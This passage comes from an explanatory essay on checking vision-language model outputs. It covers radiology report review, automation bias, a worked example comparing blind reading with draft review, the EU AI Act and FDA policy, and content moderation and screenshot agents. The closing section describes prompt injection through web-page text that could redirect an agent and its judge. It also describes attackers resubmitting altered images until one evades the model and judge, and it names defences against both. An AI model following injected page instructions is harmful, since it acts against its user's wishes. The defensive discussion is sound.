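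Radiologists disagree about step 7. In a discussion reported by Hall (2026) in *The Reading Room Podcast*, Manisha Bahl of Harvard said her department doesn't save the output of its AI for breast ultrasound. The software analyzes only the current images, so it may recommend a biopsy of a mass that Bahl knows has been stable for a year. If every output were saved, radiologists would have to justify each such disagreement in their reports, and patients might be confused. Amy Patel's breast center does save the output, partly for audits. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh added that without a saved copy, nobody can prove what an earlier version of the software showed.

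Patel and Berg have the better argument when a hospital needs to audit the model, and Bahl's objection is mostly to the paperwork. A separate quality log would avoid much of that, particularly if a radiologist could choose "unchanged since last year" from a short list of reasons. It wouldn't remove the legal worry, because a patient's lawyer might still be able to obtain the log.

The ACR wants each site to have a quality program that oversees AI before, during and after deployment. The doctor with the power to withdraw a model could reasonably belong to that program.

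### What the procedure might catch

In this invented example, 60 of 1,000 drafts contain one significant error each. The judge flags 150 drafts, including 36 of the faulty ones. That leaves 24 errors in the other 850 drafts, so a random 50 of those will contain 24 × 50 / 850 ≈ 1.4 errors on average. Together, the 150 flagged drafts and the 50 random ones contain about 37.4 errors. If radiologists read the films for these 200 drafts blind and catch 75% of the errors, they find about 28.

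The hospital could instead have radiologists check all 1,000 drafts with the draft in view. They would find 24 errors if they caught 40%, and 45 if they caught 75%.

Write $b$ for the share of errors that radiologists catch when they read blind, and $v$ for the share they catch with the draft in view. Reading the selected films blind finds more errors if

$$37.4\,b > 60\,v, \quad \text{or} \quad v < 0.62\,b$$

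With $b$ at 75%, the break-even value of $v$ is 47%. Which approach finds more errors therefore depends mainly on how much worse radiologists do when they can see the draft. If seeing the draft makes no difference, checking everything always finds more errors, because all 60 are in the drafts radiologists check.

One reason to expect a difference is the time spent on each case. If a blind reading takes five minutes and a check of a draft takes one, reading the 200 selected cases blind takes about 17 hours, the same as checking all 1,000 drafts. Errors are also about three times as common among the 200 selected reports as among all 1,000, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. The closest real evidence is the small eye-tracking study of British breast-screening readers. Their sensitivity fell by nearly half when the AI assisting them had missed the cancers, but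 the study's cases were deliberately difficult.

A hospital can measure $b$ and $v$ by planting the same errors in both kinds of work and assigning them at random. It would need to plant a fairly large number of errors. If reviewers caught 20 of 50 with the draft in view, the true rate could be from about 28% to 54%, a range that includes the break-even value.

The judge also has to flag enough of the errors. If it flagged fewer than about 30 of the 60, radiologists would find more by checking every draft, even if they caught only 40% of the errors. The 50 random reports are there to measure how many errors the judge misses. In one batch they add only about one caught error, which is too few to show much. After ten batches, radiologists would have read 500 unflagged reports and found about 11 errors in them. Allowing for the 25% they miss, that implies about 24 errors per 850 unflagged reports,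 which is the actual number.

Reading only 200 films would leave 800 reports that no radiologist had checked. The procedure above avoids this by combining the two plans.

| Plan | Reading time | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Read 200 films blind | 17 hours | 28 |
| Check all 1,000 drafts, catching 40% | 17 hours | 24 |
| Check all 1,000 drafts, catching 75% | 17 hours | 45 |
| Read 200 blind and check the other 800, catching 40% | 30 hours | 37 |

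The combined plan takes 13 more hours than checking every draft at 40% and finds 13 more significant errors. An extra hour per significant error seems well worth it, but the plan still misses 23 errors.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand what it can and can't do, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system safely. The company that builds the system must make this oversight possible, and the hospital that uses it must supply suitable people.

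These duties don't yet apply to medical AI. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, and to a separate list of sensitive uses from December 2, 2027. Taylor Wessing confirms that the 2028 date applies to medical devices.

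The details may still change. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the amended Act allows limits on specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where product law already protects people at least as well. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the acts that set these limits. Technical standards are late, and by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

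A reviewer who sees only the draft may not meet Article 14. They couldn't tell that a draft had left out a nodule or described a healthy heart as enlarged, so they would rarely have grounds to override anything. When a model's mistakes are mostly about what the image shows, it is hard to see how this reviewer could interpret its output correctly. However, the article doesn't explicitly say that the overseer must see the image, and a text-only reviewer could still press a stop button. A company might also argue that other safeguards make up for this limitation, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

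Reviewers need to see the image, but that may not be enough. Knowing about automation bias is a weak protection, since clinicians in the experiment described earlier followed wrong advice even after a warning. The planted errors used to settle the comparison in the worked example would also be good evidence of compliance. If reviewers catch almost none of them, their review provides very little oversight.

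### The American position in 2026

The FDA regulates the product but gives much less guidance on how a radiologist should check it. ACR reports that the agency's January 2026 guidance keeps software that analyzes medical images to recommend diagnoses under its authority. Software that only summarizes a radiologist's own findings may be regulated less strictly, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. A VLM that drafts a report from the film clearly belongs to the first group. An automated judge that reads the film might too, depending on what the hospital uses it for.

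In April the FDA rejected a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from review before sale. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice any change that made such software less safe, because they look at the images. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency disagreed, because the patient's true condition may not be known until the software has already led to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also noted that over several years it had put every application for one type of detection software on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a similar product on the market.

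The FDA therefore doesn't accept a radiologist's presence as a substitute for testing the software, and the evidence on how radiologists respond to AI supports that policy.

Generative AI is less settled. In September the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that was generative. A month earlier the agency had published a discussion paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor policy. The paper rates risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Several of its ideas bear on oversight, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains:

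- Testing should cover the finished product as people will use it, not the underlying model alone.
- False confidence about contested information counts as a safety failure.
- Where no single answer is correct, the comparison could be with a panel's consensus or with a typical clinician.
- A language model may grade the results, but it has to be as independent of the developers as a human expert would be.
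- The agency might accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, and suggests that formal guidance could be several steps away.

Innolitics, which advises device makers, strongly favors trading tests before sale for monitoring afterward. Monitoring catches failures that no early test could predict. But the April letter gives reason for caution. Monitoring is only as good as the answers used to check the AI. If those answers are radiologists' impressions, monitoring has the weakness the FDA found in Harrison.ai's petition. Same-day CT scans or blind readings of a random sample would be much better checks.

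Innolitics has also proposed using a language model as the grader if radiologists and engineers accept more than 95% of its verdicts. How strict that threshold is depends on how common errors are. In the worked example, a judge that passed every report without reading it would be right on 940 of 1,000, or 94%. The judge that caught 36 of the 60 errors would be right on only 862, because it also flagged 114 good reports. A regulator should ask how many of the faulty reports a judge catches.

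### Moderation, satellites and screenshots

People also check what models report about other kinds of images. A social media company may use a VLM to find pictures that break its rules. A relief agency may use one to count damaged buildings in satellite images. Software agents use screenshots of web pages to decide where to click.

| Images | What could settle a disagreement | Is anyone trying to fool the model? |
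|---|---|---|
| Chest films | CT, biopsy or follow-up | Rarely |
| Pictures on social media | Often nothing beyond the written rules | Often |
| Satellite images | A sharper image or a visit to the site | In military use |
| Screenshots | The page's code, or the result of the click | Sometimes |

Checking satellite images for building damage is the closest to radiology. A roof may look intact from above when the floors below have collapsed. The image doesn't show that damage, but somebody can go and look. But inspectors will mostly visit buildings that seem damaged, which creates the same verification bias as ordering CT scans only after a positive reading. The agency would need to send a few inspectors to buildings that look fine.

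Moderation consists largely of disputes over category boundaries. Two reviewers can see the same wounded person in a photograph and disagree about whether the picture is news or gratuitous violence. A third reviewer's vote adds no information, so the dispute should go to the people who write the rules. The disagreement is also worth recording, as with doubtful knees. Appeals later provide some evidence, but mostly about wrongly removed pictures, since few people appeal when a company leaves a picture up.

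Chew and Williams's method of correcting an automated judge could also work for content moderation, but it relies on an expert panel's verdicts. In radiology it is fairly clear who belongs on the panel, whereas for a picture that offends people in one country and not in another, the choice of panel may largely decide the verdict.

People rarely disagree about what a screenshot shows, and software can often check the answer against the page's code. But mistakes accumulate over a task. An agent that misreads one screenshot in 100 has a 39% chance of misreading at least one in a task with 50, if the mistakes are independent. Nobody can watch every step, so human review is best placed just before an action that can't be undone, such as a payment. The FDA's discussion paper lists such checkpoints among the abilities the agency might test in medical agents.

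Even with ordinary pictures, the best model in one of the general tests described earlier was clearly worse than people at judging answers about images. How much models use the image also varies from task to task. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions, with and without the images. Without them, the commercial models lost 5.7 percentage points on questions for physicians and 39.8 on questions for public health nurses. Many of the nurses' questions presumably depend on charts or tables. The 39.8-point figure is rough, because the reported scores suggest that only 36 of the questions were for public health nurses.

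A model's accuracy may fall only slightly without images even when the images change many of its answers. If images correct 15 answers in 100 and make ten others wrong, removing them lowers accuracy by only five percentage points. Xun and colleagues therefore sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly with and without the image, only with it, only without it, or neither way. A company could run the same check on its own images in an afternoon, and should do so before relying on results from another field.

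Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which DATUREX reproduces, already requires double reading outside medicine, for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the "both must agree" rule, and it suits cases where a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. But both checkers see the match that the system proposed, so their errors probably overlap, and the second check protects less than an independent one would. The Act also lets lawmakers waive the rule for police and border control where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match may do the most harm there.

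### The case against the analogy

An image moderator might reasonably object that radiology is a poor guide. Radiologists train for years, share a vocabulary, and eventually learn what was wrong with many of their patients, while moderators may have had a few weeks of training and may never find out whether they were right. Moderation also involves far more images. If a company receives ten million images a day (an invented figure) and has people look at a fifth of them for 30 seconds each, it needs about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts.

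The volume of images rules out copying the whole procedure, but it doesn't make the error rate harder to measure. A random sample of 300 images gives about as precise an estimate of the average error rate for ten million images as for ten thousand. A company that can't correct most individual mistakes can still find out how common they are and withdraw a model that makes too many.

The lack of later outcomes is a bigger difference. Planted errors partly make up for it, because the person who plants an error knows the answer even when nobody knows the truth about ordinary cases. This works for a misread sign or an invented object, but not for a picture that is borderline under a rule, where no one can plant a definite error. Radiology has never had outcomes for such cases either, and its experience with them may carry over best. Radiologists often kept disagreeing when they argued without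 a shared definition, and writing one down sometimes ended the disagreement.

Untrained reviewers may need the blind reading even more than radiologists do. The high-school students who judged knee films moved toward the model's answer on exactly the films that experts found doubtful. Reviewers who learn a job by watching a model's decisions could adopt the model's cutoff and mistake it for their own judgment, and their agreement with the model would then look like success.

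Radiology's evidence is relevant to this procedure even though models make mistakes no radiologist would, such as answering "yes" whatever the picture. Most of that evidence is about the people who do the checking, and they are human in both settings. Simple counts of a model's answers quickly reveal its strangest mistakes. But radiology's numbers shouldn't be applied elsewhere, so a catch rate from mammography is no basis for staffing a moderation team.

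The analogy with radiology is weakest when people try to deceive the system, because tumors don't adapt to what radiologists miss. If 5.5% of ordinary images get past both a model and its judge, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, someone who uploads 50 altered versions of a forbidden picture, each with that chance, will get at least one through 94% of the time. An attacker who learns from the failures will need fewer attempts. Software agents can also be attacked through text on a web page that instructs the model to do something its user never asked for, and a judge that reads the same screenshot may follow those instructions too.

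Random audits can't measure this risk because they estimate how often the system fails on ordinary images, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. A company would have to limit repeated attempts, hire people to attack its own system, and give the judge a different source of information, such as the page's code instead of the picture. These methods come from computer security, and radiologists have had little reason to develop them.
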